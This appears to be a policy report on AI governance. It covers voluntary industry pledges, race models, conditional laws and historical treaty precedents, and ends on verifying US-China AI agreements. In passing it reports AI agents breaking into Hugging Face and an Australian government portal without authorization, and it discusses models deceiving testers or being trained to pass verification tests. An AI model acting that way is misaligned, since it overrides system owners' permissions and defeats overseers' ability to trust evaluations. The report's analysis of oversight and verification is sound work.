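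A threat against a whole industry is weaker, because each company can hope that the others will do enough to satisfy legislators. Suppose that keeping a promise costs a company 10 and the threatened rule would cost it 100. If breaking the promise raises the chance of the rule by only 5 percentage points, the company expects to lose 5 and saves 10, so it breaks the promise. If the chance rises by 20 points, it expects to lose 20, so it keeps the promise. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) found that some firms still have a reason to take part when others free-ride. Free-riding is less of a problem in frontier AI, because there are so few developers that one company's conduct can change the politics for all of them, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

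A company can also use a modest promise to weaken the threat of legislation. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), a firm acts before the regulator opens negotiations. This leaves less for a law to achieve, so the regulator puts less effort into passing one. Suppose, for illustration, that the firm takes early measures costing 10, and that the chance of the rule then drops from 30% to 18%. The firm has already spent 10 and faces an 18% chance of spending another 90, so it will accept a total cost of at most 26.2, compared with 30 before. In the model, early action leaves society worse off if the regulator goes on to negotiate an agreement, but better off if the regulator can only legislate. If officials can change how strict the law is but not how likely it is to pass, early action makes no difference to welfare.

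### The chemical industry's promise

The best-studied voluntary programme is Responsible Care, which the main trade association of the American chemical industry created in 1989 and made a condition of membership. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets for reducing pollution, much as AI developers write their own safety frameworks. Each company also assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no company for falling short.

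King and Lenox compared the programme's members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions figures that American factories must report to the EPA. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

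Members initially polluted more than comparable firms. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly 50% over the period, but members did not improve faster than non-members, and by one method they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, which meant relying on the few that joined or left the programme, they found no significant effect in either direction.

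These results are hard to interpret because companies chose whether to join. If the companies that found it hardest to cut pollution joined to get help, their slow progress is not evidence against the programme. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for circumstances that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on the plant they were studying. For example, if local regulators make Dow Chemical clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow, but its plant in Louisiana has no new reason to change. They also criticized the output data that King and Lenox had used to estimate plant size, because a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

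They studied 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001 and found no reduction in pollution per employee that they could credit to the programme. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants emitted 7% to 9% more toxic air pollution per employee than similar plants outside it. The average plant was improving by 6% a year, so membership cancelled about a year of progress. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later used a larger sample and put the increase in total pollution at about 16%. The estimates vary too much to establish the size of any harm, but neither team found the improvement the industry had promised.

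The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method on 2,963 plants and found that members' safety improved. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people, who may never notice. If so, AI companies should be better at keeping promises that protect their own property, such as guarding model weights, than promises that mainly protect strangers. Their low scores for weight security in the study of the 2023 White House commitments don't fit this well, though secrecy may partly explain them.

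Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the programme existed. Members could therefore benefit from it even though their emissions were no better than other companies'.

From 2005 the association required members to obtain third-party certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared accidents at member and non-member facilities before and after the change, using 10,315 observations from 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. They found no statistically significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. The result is still a reason not to expect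 too much from the Accord's external auditors if the faults they find have no consequences.

### Programmes with a regulator behind them

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has a much better reputation. American nuclear operators founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect each other's plants. Its assessments affect what operators pay for insurance, which gives them a financial reason to take its advice. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who considered the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

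Rees attributed part of this success to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute has twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant. Both times the commission then inspected the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. There were also few nuclear operators, and regulation limited competition between them. AI developers are few too, but they compete intensely, and no federal agency has standing power to close an unsafe AI project. Rees's evidence is a detailed case study with no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the institute and how much from the commission.

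Participation by a government agency does not guarantee results either. In 1991 the EPA invited companies to join its 33/50 programme and cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, but part of that fall came before the programme began. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon concluded in 1999 that the programme had reduced emissions from participating chemical companies. In 2006 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran excluded two chemicals that the Clean Air Act was already phasing out, and did not find that the programme had reduced emissions in the chemical industry. A binding rule had apparently caused some of the reduction that earlier research credited to the voluntary programme.

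Officially, companies that joined the EPA's 33/50 programme got "no relief from normal enforcement attention", and those that stayed out got no special scrutiny (quoted in Innes and Sam, 2008). A later EPA programme, by contrast, offered members less frequent reporting and more flexible permits. Governments can make a voluntary programme more attractive in this way, but only if they have binding duties to relax. The EU's code of practice for AI similarly makes it easier for signatories to prove compliance with the AI Act.

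Lyon's *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) argues that governments may turn to voluntary programmes when political opposition makes a tax impossible. In that case, companies know that no tax is coming, so the programme is likely to be weak. The same applies to AI promises that a government seeks because it can't or won't legislate. Andrew King, who co-wrote the studies of members' emissions and shared reputation, says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. Clear and impartial checks on compliance also appear to be necessary. The Accord's auditors are a start on such checks, but the federal government has done little to threaten regulation.

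### A model of optional pledges with penalties

A government that wants to punish careless AI development may struggle to decide whom to punish, because it may not know how dangerous a technology is until companies have built it. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose letting developers choose whether to pledge to act safely and punishing only those that break the pledge.

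In one model, pairs of teams race for a large prize, and each team is either always safe or always unsafe. In the main example, an unsafe team works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. When the risk of disaster is below 33%, the teams do better overall if they are all unsafe, because getting the prize sooner outweighs the expected loss. Above 33%, they would do better if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour prevails until the risk reaches about 78%, because an unsafe team beats a safe one to the prize. The teams therefore need outside pressure to do what is best for them collectively only when the risk is between 33% and 78%.

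If a regulator or a rival punishes every unsafe team, it also punishes those in the low-risk range, where taking the risk is worthwhile. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing only when the risk is high enough, but would need to know the risk in advance.

The pledge removes the need for that knowledge. Before each race, the two teams can pledge to act safely, and the pledge takes effect only if both accept. The possible strategies are below, with descriptive names in place of the paper's abbreviations.

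| Strategy | Offers to pledge? | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safe team | No | Always safe |
| Honest risk-taker | No | Always unsafe, with no punishment |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe, even after pledging |
| Pledger | Yes | Safe if the rival also pledges, otherwise unsafe |
| Punisher | Yes | Acts like a pledger, and also slows down a rival that breaks its pledge, at some cost to its own speed |

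Han and colleagues simulated 100 teams that tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more and occasionally change at random. When the risk was low, honest risk-takers took over, and nobody punished them because they had promised nothing. Punishers took over in the lower part of the middle range of risk, and at higher risks most teams were safe without a pledge. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing. Without pledges, strong punishment that required few resources suppressed useful risk-taking, while weak punishment left too many unsafe teams in the middle range.

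Teams have a reason to pledge because pledgers and punishers act safely only when their rival has also pledged. A team that refuses therefore has to race against an unsafe opponent, while two teams that pledge share the prize safely. The penalty then keeps cheats from taking advantage of teams that pledge, although some cheats survived when punishment was inefficient.

Pledges in this model are optional to make but penalized if broken. The 2023 White House commitments and the Accord are optional both to make and to keep, so the results of Han and colleagues don't support relying on them as they stand. American consumer law is closer to the model because it can penalize a broken promise, but a company can still withdraw its promise openly, whereas a pledge in the model lasts for the whole race.

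The case for leaving the pledge optional also depends on who suffers from a disaster. In the model, the risk-taker loses its own winnings and nobody else is hurt. If a disaster also cost the public ten times the value of the prize, taking the risk would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster were below about 3%, rather than 33%. Yet honest risk-takers would still refuse the pledge at a risk of 20%, and the scheme would let them proceed. Optional pledges are therefore better suited to risks that fall mainly on the developer. For catastrophic risks, a government has a stronger reason to impose the duty on everyone.

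A government that does so needs inspectors, and how it pays them matters. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, extend the model to a system in which AI companies must use a private regulator licensed by the government. If the government pays these regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, those that deter unsafe behaviour earn no bounties and stop investing in better tests. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators every time unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. Applying this to AI auditors would require someone to check their work, for instance by asking after each incident what the last audit had examined.

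### Why companies ask for binding rules

A company can refuse to do something alone and support a law that requires it without contradicting itself. Suppose a month of extra testing costs a developer $10 million in delayed sales if all its competitors do the same, but $40 million if they don't, because customers switch to competitors. If the developer values the reduction in danger at $20 million, it will refuse to test alone but support a law that makes everyone test.

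The companies could make such an agreement themselves, but they may be unable to enforce it. King and Lenox point out that antitrust law often prevents an industry association from punishing members that break a collective agreement. AI companies already face antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow development. A legislature can impose the same duty on all the companies and enforce it.

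Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Admitting evaluators does little to slow a company down. Slowing down alone could put Anthropic behind its competitors, and it made no commitment to do that.

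OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026). By then its models had broken into Hugging Face and senators were preparing safety bills. A company that thinks a binding rule is likely loses little by supporting one, and may gain a say in what it contains. A national rule might also replace the state laws that OpenAI had complained about in 2025. OpenAI's request is therefore weaker evidence that it wants restraint than it would have been when legislation seemed remote.

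Employees of AI companies had also called for binding rules, in an open letter in July. They know more than outsiders about how their employers balance safety against speed, and they don't set corporate strategy. But many own shares in these companies, so they too have some financial interest in the outcome.

Critics of such requests object that established companies gain from rules that burden newcomers. Han and colleagues note that heavy regulation makes it harder for start-ups to enter a market and can leave a few large companies in control. Even if the law treats everyone alike, a fixed cost burdens small companies more because it takes a larger share of their revenue. A licence that takes a year to obtain would be worse still for a start-up with money for 18 months. A large company may then support a rule because it keeps out competitors, whether or not it makes AI safer.

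The objection is weaker against the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, because their revenue thresholds put most of the burden on the incumbents. A newcomer that trains a large enough model would still have to publish reports, but these would cost little compared with the training run.

When a company asks for regulation, its self-interest is a reason to look at which version of the rule it supports, but doesn't settle whether the rule is good. A developer that wants to protect its position would favour a high fixed cost for every entrant, or a licence that existing models receive automatically. A developer that mainly wants its rivals to share the cost of safety should accept duties that grow with a company's size, and outside checks that could delay its next model.

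## Tying domestic rules to what other states do

A legislature can make every developer on its territory pay for safety testing that none would pay for alone. The government then faces the same problem the developers did, because acting alone may slow its own firms while foreign rivals continue at full speed. In trade, finance and environmental policy, governments have often dealt with this problem by tying domestic duties to what other states do.

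### Five ways to share the burden

A conditional rule is a domestic requirement whose start date, strictness or scope depends on what other states do. For example, Congress could pass a law that immediately requires two weeks of government testing before each release and extends this to eight weeks once China has a similar requirement. If China never acts, each American release is delayed by only two weeks. Even someone who is sure that rivals will not accept similar rules could support such a law.

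The trust game described earlier shows why the condition helps. A state that restrains itself while its rival races gets 0, but it gets 1 if its restraint ends whenever the rival races. The rival can then no longer race alone, even if doing so would have given it 12, so it has to choose between 10 for joint restraint and 1 for a joint race. This assumes the state reacts at once. If it needs six months to notice that its rival is racing and change its own rule, the rival can race alone for that long.

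Bad drafting can defeat a conditional rule. If each of two laws takes effect only once the other is in force, neither ever does. Giving both laws the same start date solves this. A vague trigger such as "a similar duty" also lets a president who dislikes the rule keep it from taking effect by deciding that China's version is not similar enough. The law therefore needs to name the event that counts, the official who certifies it and a deadline for the decision.

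A state can also limit access to its market to compliant products, wherever the developer is based. The EU's AI Act does this, so an American company can't take European customers from Mistral AI by ignoring the Act. Such a restriction addresses the worry that rules handicap the firms they bind, but only in the home market. It doesn't help domestic firms compete abroad, and a foreign developer can give up the market and keep training at home. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, so to keep out noncompliant ones a government would have to control which models its own businesses use. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that global supply chains can make AI products nearly inscrutable to regulators who can't rely on each other's standards.

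Rules slow developers less when countries recognize each other's audits. If three countries each spend a month testing a model, one after another, they delay its release by three months, whereas a single audit accepted by all three would delay it by one. According to Trager and colleagues, the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical products, forbids countries from repeating each other's tests and has its testing bodies review one another.

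That kind of review matters because developers may look for the least demanding auditor. In the model by Bova and colleagues, good testing is expensive, so careless private regulators profit more than careful ones if a government pays them all the same and can't tell them apart. Under mutual recognition, one country's careless auditor would affect all the other countries.

Countries would also have to agree on which models need an audit. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that nearly all of the 20 jurisdictions regulate the same subjects in similar terms. But of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, 15 rely on a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea add a numerical threshold. A model that needs an audit in one country might therefore fall outside the law in another.

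The fourth device is to restrict exports of supplies, such as advanced chips, to states that stay outside an agreement. An outsider that can't buy chips has more trouble overtaking the states that slow down, which addresses their fear of falling behind. Every important supplier must cooperate for this to work. Existing export control groups have a "no undercut" policy to stop buyers from shopping around for a willing seller. Restrictions also encourage smuggling and give the excluded state a reason to build its own industry.

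Supply restrictions persuade a state to adopt safety rules only if adopting the rules would end the restrictions. Trager and colleagues expect that a state will need good safety rules to receive AI chips, but that the rules won't be enough, because governments also restrict chips for other reasons. The United States, for example, limits sales to China partly to preserve its own lead. If China would remain cut off after adopting safety rules, the controls give it no reason to adopt those rules.

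Finally, members can offer other states payments or shared benefits for joining. Rivals that would otherwise refuse may accept if joining is worth more to them. For a small country, the benefit might be safe AI technology or an international inspection service that saves it from building its own. However, states may hold out for larger payments, donors may stop paying, and the shared technology may itself be dangerous. China can afford its own regulator, so it would probably be most interested in computing power, which the United States is most reluctant to share.

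### Agreements that also have to pass at home

A government negotiating over any of these devices has to satisfy people at home as well as the other state. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes this as a two-level game. Negotiators look for terms that both governments accept at the international level, but each government also needs domestic approval from its legislature or whoever else can block the agreement. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win approval at home a "win-set". A deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap.

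Suppose the US Senate would accept a joint testing period of two to eight weeks, and China's leaders would accept anything up to five. The two sides could agree on any period from two to five weeks. If an American law already requires at least four weeks and Congress clearly won't relax it, the American position is stronger, because China has to accept four or five weeks or do without an agreement. But a law that required at least six weeks, or one that prohibited compulsory testing, would leave no terms that both sides accept.

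A domestic law can also enlarge the win-set, the range of international agreements that could be approved at home. Once firms have to follow a rule, they gain if their foreign rivals have to follow it too, so they may lobby for an agreement they would previously have opposed. But a state that has already bound its firms unconditionally has less to offer in return for the other side's restraint. A conditional rule avoids this problem because the state can still offer the stricter part in exchange.

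The US Senate can approve a treaty only with the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so Democrats would need as many Republican senators as they would to override a veto. The government could instead make an executive agreement and ask Congress to pass an ordinary law to carry it out. That law would usually need only 60 votes in the Senate.

Who negotiates may also matter. People often say that only a president with Richard Nixon's anti-communist record could have opened relations with China in 1972, because nobody could accuse him of being soft. *The Ratification Premium* accepts this logic but argues that presidents with a reputation as doves can also succeed, for instance by making deals with other members of the political elite. If Trump wanted an agreement to slow AI, the Nixon argument implies that he could get it through the Senate more easily than a president known for favouring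 AI restrictions.

### Foreign bribery, 1977 to 1997

In the mid-1970s more than 400 American companies admitted making questionable payments, many of them to foreign officials. Congress responded in December 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which made it a crime for American companies to bribe officials abroad. No other major exporting country had such a law, and in several European countries a company could deduct foreign bribes from its taxes. American firms complained that they lost contracts to competitors that could still pay bribes.

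Economists disagreed about how much business American firms lost. John Graham found in 1984 that the law did not harm their competitive position. James Hines, in *Forbidden Payment* (1995), found that American business activity in countries where bribery was common fell after 1977. In 1988 Congress softened parts of the law and asked the president to seek similar rules from other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. OECD members signed a convention against foreign bribery on 17 December 1997, twenty years after the American law.

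The convention would enter into force only after five of the ten largest exporting countries, together accounting for at least 60% of the ten's combined exports, had ratified it. It met this condition in February 1999.

Once it was clear that Congress would keep the ban, American firms' best remaining option was to have it extended to their competitors, and they helped make the convention possible. Corruption scandals in the 1990s also weakened resistance in Europe. The United States had some leverage over foreign companies because its law covers those that list shares on American exchanges. The German company Siemens paid $800 million in 2008 to settle American bribery charges.

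AI developers could form the same kind of lobby if Congress bound them first. OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules suggests that they might, although it concerned only American law. But an exporter can survive losing some contracts for twenty years, while a frontier developer held back that long would no longer be at the frontier. China has also never joined the OECD convention.

The bribery case also shows that the domestic argument can reopen after an international agreement. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in new enforcement of the 1977 law, arguing that it made American companies less competitive. The Justice Department resumed enforcement that June under narrower guidelines.

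### Bank capital, 1983 to 1988

A bank's capital is, roughly, its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. More capital makes a bank safer but can make its loans more expensive. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not service its debts, which endangered the large American banks that had lent to it. The Reagan administration wanted Congress to approve more money for the International Monetary Fund. Congress agreed in November 1983, but it also passed the International Lending Supervision Act, which required regulators to set minimum capital levels for banks and to encourage other governments to strengthen their banks' capital.

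American banks complained that Japanese rivals held much less capital and could undercut them. In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a common standard, which foreign banks might have to meet to do business in New York and London. Japan and the other main banking countries then negotiated the Basel Accord, which the central banks' committee in Basel published in July 1988. It required international banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.

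The agreement took less than five years because two countries controlled financial centres that no large international bank could avoid. Regulators also had a ratio they could calculate from a bank's accounts, and each government feared that the collapse of a foreign bank would spread to its own. But banks learned to take more risk while still meeting the ratio by choosing the riskiest loans within each category. Japan also won the right to count part of the unrealized gains on its banks' shareholdings as capital, and much of that capital disappeared when Japanese share prices fell after 1989.

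For AI, the American and European markets are a partial equivalent of New York and London. But Chinese developers have a large market at home, so they need American customers less than Japanese banks needed American finance. Regulators also lack a numerical measure of how safe a model is. Training compute is easy to state as a threshold, but it measures the scale of training, not the quality of the safeguards.

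### Ozone, 1978 to 1987

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs from most aerosol sprays in 1978, over the objections of producers who considered the science unproven. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, required only a 30% cut in aerosol use and a limit on production capacity.

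These domestic rules at first narrowed the negotiations, because each side wanted the other to adopt the law it already had. The United States and its allies proposed a worldwide ban on aerosols, which would have cost them almost nothing. The Europeans proposed a worldwide limit on capacity, which left their factories room to grow.

American producers of CFCs opposed further national limits in the early 1980s, but in 1986 their association supported an international limit. They expected more regulation at home and didn't want to face it alone. Trager and colleagues report that the wish for a level playing field is thought to have contributed to the industry's support. DuPont, the largest producer, had also done the research it needed to sell substitutes if a limit created a market for them.

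Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The treaty combined several of the five devices.

- It would enter into force only when at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986, had ratified it. No small group of early ratifiers could therefore end up carrying the burden alone. It took effect on 1 January 1989.
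- Within a year of that date, members had to stop importing CFCs from states outside the treaty. They later restricted exports to outsiders and imports of products that contained CFCs.
- Developing countries with low consumption had ten extra years to comply. In 1990 members added a fund to pay their costs, with $160 million for the first three years and a further $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

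Frontier AI, like the CFC industry, has few producers, and some of its possible harms would also be global. But governments could measure CFCs in tonnes, and by the late 1980s they largely agreed about the damage. Producers could also sell substitutes for CFCs. AI developers have no comparable substitute for a more capable model, so a strict limit would cost them more.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

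Trager and colleagues combine these devices in a proposal for an International AI Organization that would certify whether each country regulates its developers properly. It would work in four steps.

1. A group of states agrees on minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and applies them to its own firms.
3. The organization checks both the law and whether the state enforces it.
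4. Certified states refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and may refuse to sell them chips.

Aviation works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how states supervise their airlines. It can't ground aircraft, but American officials can bar a country's airlines from the United States if they find that the country's supervision falls short of ICAO's standards. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assesses states' controls on money laundering. FATF's *grey list* (2026) names countries under closer monitoring that have promised to fix weaknesses within an agreed time.

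In one version of the proposal, a state would have to license developers, large training runs and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computers to unlicensed developers, so a company would struggle to train a large model without the regulator knowing. The suggested threshold for licensing a training run is 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's. The proposal dates from 2023, and its designers expected to adjust the number.

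States are often reluctant to punish each other for breaking an agreement, because each would rather another state did it. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest requiring states to apply the trade restrictions in order to be certified. A state that stopped applying them would lose its certificate, so enforcement would be the default. However, if an important market left the scheme, others might follow.

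Research by Steven Hoffman and others on the effects of treaties found that agreements tied to trade were much more likely to achieve their aims. However, governments may accept trade measures mainly when they already care about the result, in which case the measures would explain only part of that success.

National regulators would inspect the most advanced firms, which would limit what foreign inspectors could learn about the firms' methods. But the organization might need some of the firms' secrets to write good standards. A state could recommend a standard without explaining the research behind it, much as states share intelligence on nuclear programmes without revealing their sources. Other states would then have less reason to accept the standard. The proposal also excludes military AI, so a state could keep its certificate even if its armed forces were racing to develop AI.

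Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the regime. The United States currently could not meet a standard that requires licences, because the White House has ruled them out. China exempts private research from its main rules on generative AI. The EU could start with other countries that have AI laws, but if they excluded American models, their own businesses would lose access to the best ones. These countries might have more leverage if they restricted supplies, since the Netherlands and Japan make machines that chip factories everywhere need.

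### Showing that a state is holding back

All of these arrangements depend on each state believing that the others will keep their word. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained the ability. This kind of restraint concerns how a state uses AI and doesn't require it to slow development, but the signals they describe could also help a state show that it is keeping a promise to slow down.

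A promise alone is weak evidence of a state's intentions, because a state that means to break it can say the same things as one that means to keep it. Patell and Guest therefore compare four kinds of costly signal.

| Signal | When the state pays | An example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Spending on research to make models follow rules |
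| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that research |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets that a third party holds and can confiscate |

In the model, sunk and instalment costs can't show that a state is peaceful. A state that secretly plans to dominate others gains even more from avoiding an early attack than a peaceful state does, so it will accept any cost a peaceful state would. Tying hands works only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain. If a state values dominance at 100 and its reputation at 20, it will break its word. Powerful AI makes this worse, because a state that dominates the world has little need to care what others think. A state's leaders or their aims may also change before the promise matters.

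A promise to slow development is easier to signal in one respect. A state that plans to race wants to get ahead, so leaving chips idle hurts it more than it hurts a cautious state. That makes idle chips better evidence of a state's intentions than the sunk costs in the model. They are evidence only if the state has no secret project elsewhere, so the signal still depends on verification.

A government can also use a binding rule to limit its own future choices. Congress would have to repeal the rule in public, which would give rivals some warning. But a president can stop enforcing a statute without repealing it, as the 2025 pause in enforcing the US law against foreign bribery showed.

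One of the more speculative ideas that Patell and Guest discuss is for a country to house many of its AI chips in a place it doesn't control. The country could use them over the internet, but the host could seize or destroy them if the country broke its promise. In a joint slowdown, each side could put chips at risk this way. Each would have to risk enough chips to deter cheating, and the United States is very unlikely to accept such a loss of control today.

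The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a "snapback" provision, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically if a participant reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so no single ally of Iran could block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China refused to recognize them, which shows that even an automatic penalty depends on states to enforce it.

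### When going first is likely to work

In all three histories, the domestic rule lasted until other countries adopted one too. Because all three ended in agreement, they can't show how often a state goes first and nobody follows. Even the fastest agreement took nearly five years, many times as long as the current American lead in AI. A government that binds its firms first should therefore choose duties that they can bear for years without being slowed much, and make stricter ones conditional on what rivals do.

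The table compares the conditions that helped in each case with those in frontier AI. The bribery convention had the least favourable conditions and took the longest. For AI, the most promising duties are those that outsiders can check and that apply to the few companies and chip suppliers at the frontier.

| Condition | Foreign bribery | Bank capital | Ozone | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
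| Few suppliers | No, but a few countries dominated exports | Partly: large banks from about a dozen countries | Yes: a small number of chemical companies | Yes for frontier models and advanced chips, but open weights spread quickly |
| A checkable duty | Weak: bribes are secret | Yes, though banks could exploit the ratio | Yes: tonnes produced and traded | Partly: outsiders can check reports and large data centres more easily than the safety of a model |
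| A valuable market | Partly: American stock exchanges | Yes: New York and London | Yes: trade in CFCs and products containing them | Partly: the US and EU markets are valuable, but China's own is large |
| A shared harm | Weak until the scandals of the 1990s | Yes: bank failures can spread | Yes: ozone loss affects every country | Disputed: a catastrophe could affect everyone, but governments disagree about how likely it is |

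## Verification and the talks between the United States and China

A U.S. rule that depends on what China does is useful only if Washington can find out what that is. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026).

### Why mistrust can block a deal both sides want

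In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each state gets 10 from joint restraint, 1 from a joint race and 12 from racing alone, so both race if neither can see what the other is doing. If each state has a probability p of catching a cheat early enough to start racing too, cheating brings 12 − 11p on average, which is less than 10 when p is above about 18%. Inspections could therefore deter cheating even if they caught only one cheat in five in time.

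Verification has to be much more reliable when more is at stake. If racing while the other state held back had a payoff of 100, because the winner could dominate the other permanently, each state would need to catch cheating 91% of the time. An agreement to test models can therefore survive with weaker verification than an agreement not to build superintelligence.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the most detailed study of what states could verify. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible. They also describe two difficulties with verification that also affect AI. The first is that absence is harder to prove than presence, so a state can show inspectors an idle data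 centre but cannot easily prove that it has no others. The second is that the evidence that shows compliance may also help a rival copy a model or attack it.

A state can gather some evidence on its own with satellites and spies. But Harack and colleagues argue that these methods cannot reliably reveal what a rival's computers are calculating, so checking compliance with detailed rules requires the rival's cooperation. The table lists promises from easiest to hardest to check.

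| Promise | How the other state could check | Likely error or evasion | Secrets exposed | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Compare notices with accounts from victims and staff | Silence about incidents that harm no outsider | Weaknesses in models and safeguards | Yes |
| Declare large data centres | Satellite images, power records, visits | Small or disguised sites | Little, unless a site also serves the military | Yes, for large sites |
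| Declare AI chips | Factory and sales records, spot checks | Smuggled chips and old stock | Customers and total computing power | Partly |
| Limit the size of training runs | Monitor power, network traffic and chips | Splitting a run between sites or disguising it | Training methods | Only where the operator cooperates |
| Test models before release | Run agreed tests on the model | Training a model to pass, or releasing a different one | Model weights and the tests themselves | Yes, for commercial models |
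| Limit improvements in algorithms | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | A few loyal researchers who say nothing | The research itself | Barely |

### Incidents and data centres

Verifying incident notices takes no new technology, because if an AI agent breaks into a computer system abroad, the victim has its own evidence. In one such break-in in June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The developer's government also has a selfish reason to report a break-in quickly, because the affected country might mistake it for a deliberate attack.

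An incident inside a laboratory is easier to hide. If a model deceives its testers but harms no outsider, the rival state will probably learn of it only from an employee. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use. They can't say how well such programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A prompt notice is also risky for the sender, since it may reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it.

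Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The cooling equipment distinguishes them from other buildings. Satellites may miss smaller data centres.

Whether satellite detection is good enough depends on the size of the training run an agreement prohibits. At a realistic 40% of full speed, 10,000 such chips would take about 290 days to reach the 10^26 operations in California's law. Satellites could therefore find most single sites capable of completing such a run within a year. They could not verify a limit of 10^24, which Trager and colleagues suggested for licensing, because 500 chips could reach it in 23 days at full speed, using about half a megawatt.

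Electricity meters have similar limits. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). That is an average of 150 kilowatts, far below the power use of the sites that satellites can reliably find. A meter also can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

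### Counting chips

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these processors need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre.

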